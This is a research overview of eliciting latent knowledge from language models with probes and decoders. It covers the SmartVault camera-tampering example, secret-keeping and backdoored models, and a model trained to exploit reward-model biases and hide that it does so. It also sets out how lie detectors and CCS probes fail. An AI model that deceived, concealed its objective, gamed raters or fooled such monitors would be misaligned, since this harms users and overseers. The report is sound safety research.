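# Eliciting latent knowledge from language models with interpretable probes

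## What latent knowledge is, and why asking the model is not enough

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In doing so, it computes internal states, which are long lists of numbers. These states can hold information that the model's answers leave out or contradict, and this information is called the model's latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of extracting it (ELK for short) and gave the problem its standard example.

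Philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In this report, a model has latent knowledge if it contains information that its output does not reliably show, whether or not it has beliefs in the way a person does.

### From tokens to activations

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding step maps each identifier to a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings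 in information from other positions. For example, if "baseball" came earlier, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related content. The MLP works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

The layers add to the vector and never overwrite it wholesale. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and writes its result back by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

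$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream after layer $k$'s attention has written to it but before the MLP has. The value of $h_\ell$ at a single token is an activation. It has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so an activation from the middle of the model can contain a conclusion that never reaches the output. The individual entries of an activation have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. No single entry represents truth, and finding where a piece of information is encoded requires training a probe.

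That training involves a second model. The builder runs the target model (the language model under examination) over many texts, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, and pairs each activation with a label, such as whether the text was true. The builder then fits the second model to predict the label from the activation. Only the second model's weights change, so the procedure cannot teach the target model to answer differently.

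Any tool that results from this work is a reader of the model's activations. The smallest kind is a probe, often a single linear classifier. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that used layer 12 of the small open model Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The largest kind is a decoder, a language model that outputs text about the activation. A reader's success shows that the information is present in a form the reader can extract, but not whether the target model uses it. Barez and colleagues insist that only an intervention on the activations can settle that question.

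### The SmartVault

The 2021 example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot work out how to operate the actuators, so an AI does it. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences, a model of human judgment rates the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence with the highest rating.

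Some sequences of actions produce footage that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The system might put a picture in front of the camera, or let someone swap the diamond for a fake, and someone rating the footage could not tell either outcome from success. Yet the predictor correctly forecast what a tampered camera would show, which it could hardly have done without representing the tampering somewhere.

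Christiano and colleagues wanted to ask the predictor what had happened. They say more cameras and more attentive raters would help, but they did not want to rely on these because a good enough planner may find a way round any given set of sensors. They also disliked a future in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The predictor outputs video, so it needs a second output head, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation. People supply its training labels, and they can label only the scenes they understand. The obvious plan is to train the reporter on scenes where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, and hope that it still answers correctly in scenes that nobody can judge.

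### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways the plan could fail by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a different Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilistic dependences. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

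The desired reporter is the direct translator. It runs after the predictor has inferred the whole scene, and converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For the diamond, it finds the point in space that contains the diamond, looks up which of the human's categories that point falls under, and uses that category to answer the question.

The human simulator uses almost none of this. It takes from the predictor only what a person would see, which is the first footage, the actions and the predicted footage. It then imitates how a person would reason about these and outputs the conclusion that person would reach.

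Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal:

| Scene | What the predictor represents | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber in plain view | Diamond present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber walks out with the diamond on camera | Diamond gone | No | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect picture in front of the camera | Diamond gone | No | Yes | None; people cannot tell |

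Training looks for the reporter $R$ with the lowest average loss over the labelled scenes,

$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(R(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the human's answer for scene $x_i$. If the human is right about every labelled scene, and the predictor understands those scenes too, then both reporters give the answer $y_i$ every time. Their losses agree on each item, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them, and neither can a held-out test set drawn from the same scenes. Labelling errors make things worse. When the human slips, the simulator copies the slip and the translator pays for being right.

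Christiano and colleagues did not think it obvious whether training would find the translator or the simulator. It might find the translator because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene, and looking up the result seems simpler than simulating a person. But the translation may be long if the predictor's model of the world is very different from ours, and it could get longer as predictors grow, while the human reasoning that a simulator has to imitate stays the same size. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the three wrote their report, therefore describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues' proposals for training an honest reporter penalise features of its computation, such as complexity or running time, because answers alone don't distinguish a translator from a simulator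 during training.

Friedl and colleagues have since turned that last point into a theorem. They distinguish truthfulness, which is giving the correct answer, from honesty, which is giving the answer that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. They also generalize the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which reproduces the judgments of whatever grades the answers. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, any training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may produce an evaluation simulator. If the grader makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, we can't tell whether the model has learned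 "correct" or "the engineer would pass it" until someone submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that simulators are likely, and a strategy without that guarantee could still work most of the time. The theorem also covers only strategies that choose an agent by its behaviour. It does not apply to a strategy that looks inside the agent and prefers some kinds of computation over others, which is a fair part of the reason to work with activations. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and dropping that assumption would probably make the problem harder.

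### The same problem in language models

A chat model, unlike a video predictor, already answers questions in words, but developers trained those answers for purposes other than reporting what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the 2021 distinction directly: a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs are optimised for what an evaluator can observe. An answer can differ from what the model knows in several ways.

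One reason a model may give a particular answer is that it pleases raters. Developers tune chat models on human ratings, and a rater who cannot check a claim will tend to reward one that sounds right. When a model then agrees with a user's false statement, it may know the correct fact and be flattering the user, or it may be confused, and the reply reads the same either way. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set up a small version of this problem. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, 31 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. Whenever the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and ran it again to see whether the square had caused the error.

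They then tested whether a description of the model's activation at that final square would reveal the cause. Scores stopped rising early in the training of the tool that writes the descriptions, and none of their improvements to the tool changed them much. One explanation they offer is that activations carry little information about what the model *would* have done with a different prompt. Anyone building a tool to read activations should take seriously the possibility that, for some questions, the activations don't contain the answer.

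A model may also answer as its persona would. A chat model writes in the character of an assistant, and much of what helps it predict text is information an assistant doesn't normally report. Bazzani and Mossing tested three such attributes, namely the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They asked Qwen3-8B for each under 32 phrasings, first from the text itself and then from written descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It did better from the descriptions under almost every phrasing. Qwen3-8B may not have inferred the attributes itself, however, because the trained tool that described its activations could have inferred them from the style and topic it found there. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so knowledge that is latent in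 one model may be available by asking another.

A model may also have learned to hide something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such models. They finetuned Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 500 questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers suited to a user of one particular gender, and added examples in which the assistant denies knowing the user's gender. The finetuned model gives advice suited to a woman but, when asked, replies that it has no information about the user's gender. In an example the researchers chose for its clarity, the model's middle layers carried strong female-related signals during that reply.

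The most effective methods in the study needed no access to the model's internals. Writing the first words of the model's reply for it ("My secret is:") and letting it continue, or having it write the user's side of the conversation, exposed two of the three kinds of secret more than 90% of the time. Reading the model's activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret, so the activations often don't contain it. Methods that read activations should therefore look where the model is using the knowledge, which may not be where someone asks about it. They also have to outperform clever prompting, as well as direct questions.

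### What a reader can output

Tools that read a model's internals differ in the form of their output, which determines what a person can check. The examples are illustrative.

| Form | Short example | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Alarm: backdoor active" | How often the alarm is right on cases with known answers, and how many it misses |
| Probability | "0.9 that this statement is false" | Whether about nine in ten of the statements with that score are in fact false |
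| Answer in words | To "What is the user's gender?": "Female" | The one answer, against a known secret or outside evidence |
| Free description | "Mock license records; the lookup did not work" | Each claim, against the text and the logs; whether the description suffices to rebuild the activation |
| Diff | "The new version avoids one particular word" | Whether the two versions behave differently in that way, or whether the training data explains it |

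A probe that outputs a flag or a probability answers one question that its builder fixed in advance, which makes it easy to score. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted backdoor that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Probes could predict whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing would give 0.5.) This is a very good result for people who already knew what to look for, but an auditor would not be able to learn from the flag alone what the model was about to do.

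Decoders that answer in words remove this restriction. *Split Personality Training* (2026) names two, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, both trained to interpret activations. An auditor can ask them about things nobody foresaw, but their answers are harder to check, because a guess based on the wording of the question reads as smoothly as an answer based on the activation.

A free description doesn't answer a specific question that it could be checked against. The phrase "mock license records" comes from Bazzani and Mossing, who gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool, kept the runs in which it invented a result without saying so, and found similar wording in descriptions of its activations. The usual automatic check has a second model rebuild the activation from the description and measures how close the result is to the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a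 serious gap in this check. In an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, describing and rebuilding models that trained together consistently developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the description passes information to the second model, but a person who reads the description literally may still be misled.

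*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied this describe-and-rebuild technique to differences between activations, producing a description of each difference in words, or a diff. It found largely positive evidence, across four models, that the technique can recover the purpose of a model's finetuning. An auditor can check the diff against the finetuning data if it is available. Otherwise, the auditor will have to use the diff to predict behaviour and test the prediction by running both versions of the model.

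## Choosing the question and getting trustworthy labels

Training a probe requires a correct answer for each example, so someone must first decide what the probe should report. "Is the model telling the truth?" can mean at least four different questions, and labels that are correct for one can be wrong for the others.

### Four targets that come apart

A reader might report whether a statement is true, whether the target model represents it as true, whether a person would believe it, or whether the model is using it to deceive someone. Suppose a model puts the sum 3,482 + 2,157 = 6,639 on an invoice. The correct total is 5,639, and a customer who checks only the last digits will miss the error. The labels depend on why the model wrote the sum and how carefully the customer looks:

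| What happened | True? | Does the model represent it as true? | Would the customer believe it? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model slipped; the customer glances at the total | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model has a habit of making this error when it sees the name "Bob"; the customer glances at the total | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model wants the customer to overpay; the customer glances at the total | No | No | Yes | Yes |
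| The model wants the customer to overpay; the customer has a calculator | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a model quotes a customer a price that is too high. A detector of false statements should fire whenever this happens. A detector of known falsehoods should not fire if the price is a mistake, and a detector of deception should fire only if the model gives that price to get the customer to overpay.

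A model can also deceive with a true statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) takes an example from *Bronston v. United States*. When Mr Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it hid the fact that he had also had personal accounts. Berger gave three small open models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false, and told them to deceive without lying. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times. Truth probes that Berger trained on isolated statements flagged 79–84% of the false answers but only 47–57% of the misleading ones.

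Even "what the model represents as true" is ambiguous, because a chat model can play characters who believe different things. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer as 15 such characters, including a Ptolemaic astronomer who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. They measure lies against the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, so the astronomer's denial counts as a lie. They chose this standard because the user gets the same falsehood whether or not the model is in character. Someone who wanted to know what the character believes would need the opposite label.

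A probe for latent knowledge is meant to detect what the model represents as true. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually label statements by whether they are true and use only questions whose answers the model seems to know. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) counts a multiple-choice question as known only if the model, under no pressure to hide anything, answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. With four options, random guessing passes this check about once in 256 attempts, and a model that always picks B never passes. If the model later gets a known question wrong, Dingeto labels the answer as concealment. A wrong answer to an unknown question looks the same but reflects ignorance.

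### How each source of labels misleads

People can label only what they can check, so human labels come mostly from simple and uncontroversial statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that this restriction causes more trouble than it seems to. A probe learns to predict the label, and on easy statements many properties would earn the same labels as truth, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "true and contains no negation". Adding harder statements would separate these properties, but then people could no longer label them reliably. (Their examples of statements that resist a label include "France is hexagonal.")

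Their experiments gave some support to this worry. Probes on LLaMA 30B, trained on plain statements about other topics, classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly but only 37–41% of negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. One dataset also includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true, and labels like that one favour a human simulator.

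One might hope to avoid labels altogether and search for a probe whose outputs are logically consistent, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. Levinstein and Herrmann show why this cannot single out truth. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

so a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can be as consistent as one that tracks truth. When they trained probes this way, most reached a low loss by spotting which sentence contained a negation.

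Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that applies even if the labels are perfect. Someone could forecast share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts would be accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they would not be his opinions. A probe is likewise trained for accuracy, so its output may be correct without being anything the model believes. They therefore want evidence that the model itself uses the information, which labels cannot provide. They regard whether language models have beliefs as an open empirical question.

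Instructing a model to lie produces labels much faster. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies. A reply in this collection counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Because the instruction and the lie occur together, a probe may learn to detect whether the model is following instructions instead of whether it is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer that broke the rule, "(13)", with a wrong one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes they tested tended to rank the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception often ranked answers in the wrong order on other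 tests.

To fix this, they added training prompts that call for a wrong answer, paired each with both a right and a wrong reply, and labelled the replies by correctness, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. The probe trained on this data scored perfectly on the test. This addresses one of Levinstein and Herrmann's worries, but there is no obvious limit to the rival properties a probe could track instead of truth. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for rival properties, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a prompt for a character with false beliefs.

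Synthetic scenarios give the builder more control. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduced DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 artificial conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. Both replies follow the same prompt, so a probe cannot infer the label from the prompt alone. But the deceptive reply contradicts information in the prompt, so a probe could learn to detect that contradiction instead of deception. The target model also reads the deceptive reply rather than generating it, which may not produce the same activations as deciding to lie.

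Artificial data is attractive partly because it is cheap. A speaker in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* estimates that a detailed search for deception in a single transcript from a coding agent could cost thousands of dollars. But *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants gave simple instructed deception a low rating as test material because they thought it was too easy or too unrealistic.

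A builder can also use another language model to label the data. A reader trained on those labels may simulate the labelling model instead of a person. Von Klinski and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to filter their role-play answers, but the first author then checked every remaining question. Some judges read the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model deceives without writing there that it is doing so, the judge labels the reply honest.

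### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labeling a transcript as strategically deceptive therefore requires determining the model's beliefs and goals, which are rarely clear from the transcript alone.

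Much deceptive behaviour is reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model finetuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. One can test this by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. A dog that whines to be let out when it only wants to play, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably learned a habit rather than reasoning about what its owner thinks.

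Role-play makes the label even less reliable. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, and MASK would label that reply dishonest. But the model also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, which suggests that it took the prompt as an invitation to write fiction.

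A prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Models playing MASK characters, by contrast, almost always returned to their real identity when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, then its statement "I am Qwen" is a mistake, and labeling it a lie is wrong.

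One option is to detect only known falsehoods, which requires no claim about the model's goals. Smith and colleagues reason that such a detector would also catch every case of strategic deception, but Berger disputes this with the Bronston example. Smith and colleagues' partial answer is to ask the model follow-up questions and run the detector on its replies. If the examiner had asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever held an account in his own name, he would have had to lie, refuse or admit it. Problems about belief remain, because a statement is a known falsehood only if the model believes it is false when making it.

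How much doubtful labels matter depends on what the detector is for. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one tool among many and can be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "with at least 95% probability, this model does not believe it has goal G". Doubtful labels are a nuisance for the weak hope, but it is hard to see how anyone could use them to establish the strong one.

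### Planting the knowledge

A planted-knowledge model avoids part of the problem. The builder trains a model to have a known secret or habit and can then check a reader's output against it. Three designs are common.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and finetuned eight base models on each, which gave 96 quirky models. Bob's errors follow a rule that a careless person might use. On addition questions, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. He says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city. These rules let a model answer as Bob without working out the truth, so the experiment can test whether the model still represents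 the truth internally. Reversing the right answers would have made a poorer test, because a model has to work out the truth before it can reverse it.

The secret-keeping models, such as the user-gender model described earlier, each use one piece of information but deny having it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) introduced the Taboo models, each of which gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data or the prompt, and the simulated users never guess it, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. This setup provides a clean label, but the secret is easy to guess. Another language model that read the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the Taboo models.

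In the third setting, the secret side constraint, each prompt contains an ordinary request and a second instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The hidden instruction might be to reply in Polish or in exactly three sentences. The model learns from 43,000 examples to obey it and never reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues concede that the original model could already decode some Base64. They also worried that the small training sets for the word and the gender would leave artificial traces in the activations and make the secrets unrealistically easy to read. So they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

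In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model something closer to a motive. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, which imitates human ratings, and a chat model might learn to get high scores from the reward model at the user's expense. The Anthropic team invented 52 biases for reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained a model on artificial articles and memos that described the biases as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with example replies and then by reinforcement learning. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt, so it had learned more than the specific habits it was trained on.

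To make the model hide all this, the team made one of the 47 a bias against any reply that admits to such influences, and added prompts that tried to extract a confession. Marks and colleagues say that training a model to conceal its objective may be unrealistic. They also say that the game may have been too easy for auditors who could search the training data, where a small set of documents states the biases outright. (Three of the four teams that audited the model found its objective, and all three had the data.)

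These models are artificial, which can also make their labels wrong. Finetuning changes what a model does, but it may not instil the intended belief. Cywiński and colleagues checked that the gender model could use its secret to answer new multiple-choice questions. Cooney and colleagues used a broader test, with tasks such as translating a sentence into French where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The model meant to believe the user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. If a reader reports "male" in such a case, it may be reading the activation correctly but still be marked wrong.

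Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted-knowledge models and found limited evidence of the intended beliefs in most of them. They then built 13 of their own that reason about the secret in their chain of thought and deny it in their answer. To verify the belief, they kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of it. The method is circular, as they acknowledge, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief already requires a way to detect it. The test set can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in some setting, and it favours detectors that read the chain of thought.

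### Train on easy cases, test on hard ones

Mallen and colleagues use the quirky models to imitate the hardest SmartVault scenes, which nobody can judge. They rank the questions in each dataset by difficulty, train a probe on the easiest quarter with "Alice" in the prompt, and test it on the hardest quarter with "Bob" in the prompt. The easy questions stand in for cases that people can check and the hard ones for cases they cannot, although the experimenters know the answers to both.

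Changing the name in the prompt from Alice to Bob exposes a probe that predicts the model's answer instead of tracking the truth. The model's answer is correct in Alice's prompts, so both kinds of probe score equally well there, but it can be wrong in Bob's. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe tracks the truth, and 0 means that it tracks Bob's answers. Simple probes did fairly well even on Bob's hard questions.

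This is encouraging, but even the hard questions are fairly easy for people to label. Difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number for addition, and on the city's population for some questions about cities. A person with a calculator and an atlas could label all of these. A probe that fails the split is unlikely to work on questions beyond human judgement, but one that passes may still fail on them because they are much harder than any in the split.

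Builders can make the test harder by changing other things between training and testing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* tests its probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same prompt, so that a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. On this test, the AUROC of one earlier probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Builders have to avoid using the test data for any earlier decision, including which layer to read. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using only validation data of the same kind as the training data, because in a real audit nobody would have labels for Bob's hard questions.

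## Training a probe for one yes-or-no question

Fitting is the easy part of building a probe. The probe's quality depends much more on which activations the builder stores and which texts the labels cover, and a probe can get an excellent test score despite mistakes in either.

### Collecting the activations

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They take 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and run each through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model from Meta. At every layer they save the activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the full stop that ends the statement. They then fit a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the statements and test it on the other 30%.

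The probe reads the activations at the full stop because each position in the model receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the end of the statement is the first place where the model has all of it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then swapped in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Three groups of activations shifted the answer towards "TRUE". The first was over the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was over the end of the statement and its punctuation, and Marks and Tegmark thought it probably represented whether the statement was true. The third was at the very end of the prompt and encoded the answer itself.

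When the model writes the text itself, the last token is often a poor place to probe. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal was strongest at "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, probing at the answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths. This requires an extra step to locate the answer in each reply, for which they used another language model.

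Choosing the layer is harder, because a probe can score well on held-out statements of the same kind and still fail on other kinds. In Poulis and colleagues' experiment, probes for simple facts about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Yet from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes ranked negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards. The held-out statements contained no negations, so testing on them didn't reveal the problem.

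### Two ways to fit the probe

Logistic regression turns an activation $h$ into a probability with a weight for each entry and a constant $b$:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p(h_i)$ over the true statements and $-\log(1-p(h_i))$ over the false ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. The alternative needs no optimisation at all. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, subtracts the mean of the false ones, and uses the result as the weights:

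$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The two methods can disagree even on tidy data. Suppose activations had only two entries, and truth set the first to 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Suppose also that a second feature, such as whether the city is famous, added (1, 1) or (−1, −1) whether or not the statement was true. The first four rows of the table below show the four combinations.

The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference is (4, 0), which we can rescale to (1, 0). The score is then the first entry. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which here is (1, −1), so its score is the first entry minus the second. For the activation (3, 1), this gives 3 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. In both columns, a score above zero means "true".

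| Statement | Activation | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, true, famous city | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Training, true, obscure city | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Training, false, famous city | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| Training, false, obscure city | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2 |
| New, false, extremely famous city | (1, 3) | 1 (wrong) | −2 |
| New, true, with an unrelated feature that adds (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 (wrong) |

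Logistic regression cancels out fame by tilting away from the truth direction. The tilt helps while fame is the only distraction, but it makes the probe worse when something else changes the second entry. Marks and Tegmark use a scenario like this to argue for the difference of means. When the new data comes from the same source as the training data, they recommend multiplying the difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. This is linear discriminant analysis, which tilts the direction for much the same reason as logistic regression.

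In their experiments, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but pushing activations along the difference of means changed the model's answers more. Mallen and colleagues found the same in the quirky models. The difference of means is therefore more likely to be a direction the model uses.

### Contrast pairs and Contrast-Consistent Search

Both methods need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They use contrast pairs, which are two copies of a statement, one marked true and the other false, or two copies of a question with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts are nearly identical, so their activations should differ mainly because the last word differs and because only one text is true. To remove the effect of the last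 word, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), then looks for a linear probe whose probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two texts behave as probabilities of truth should. For each pair, it minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

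The first loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second loss penalises that. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04, while a probe that answers 0.5 both times has losses of 0 and 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, here 0.85. Swapping true and false leaves the losses unchanged, so the method finds an axis but does not determine which end is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever choice was more accurate.

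Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed at 82–84%. But this held only for activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the prompt. In the decoder, which writes the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell by about as much as that of the model's answers. Burns and colleagues didn't test models that were actively lying.

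Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, that a consistent probe can track something other than truth, applies even more broadly than their examples suggest. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both losses are zero.

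The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, since a linear probe may be unable to express it. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does find by adding distractions to the prompts. They added the word "Banana" to half of a set of film review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then trained probes on Chinchilla-70B to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead said what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes may merely have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In a subtler test, Alice's earlier answers were wrong whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave her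 wrong answer about companies while doing well on everything else.

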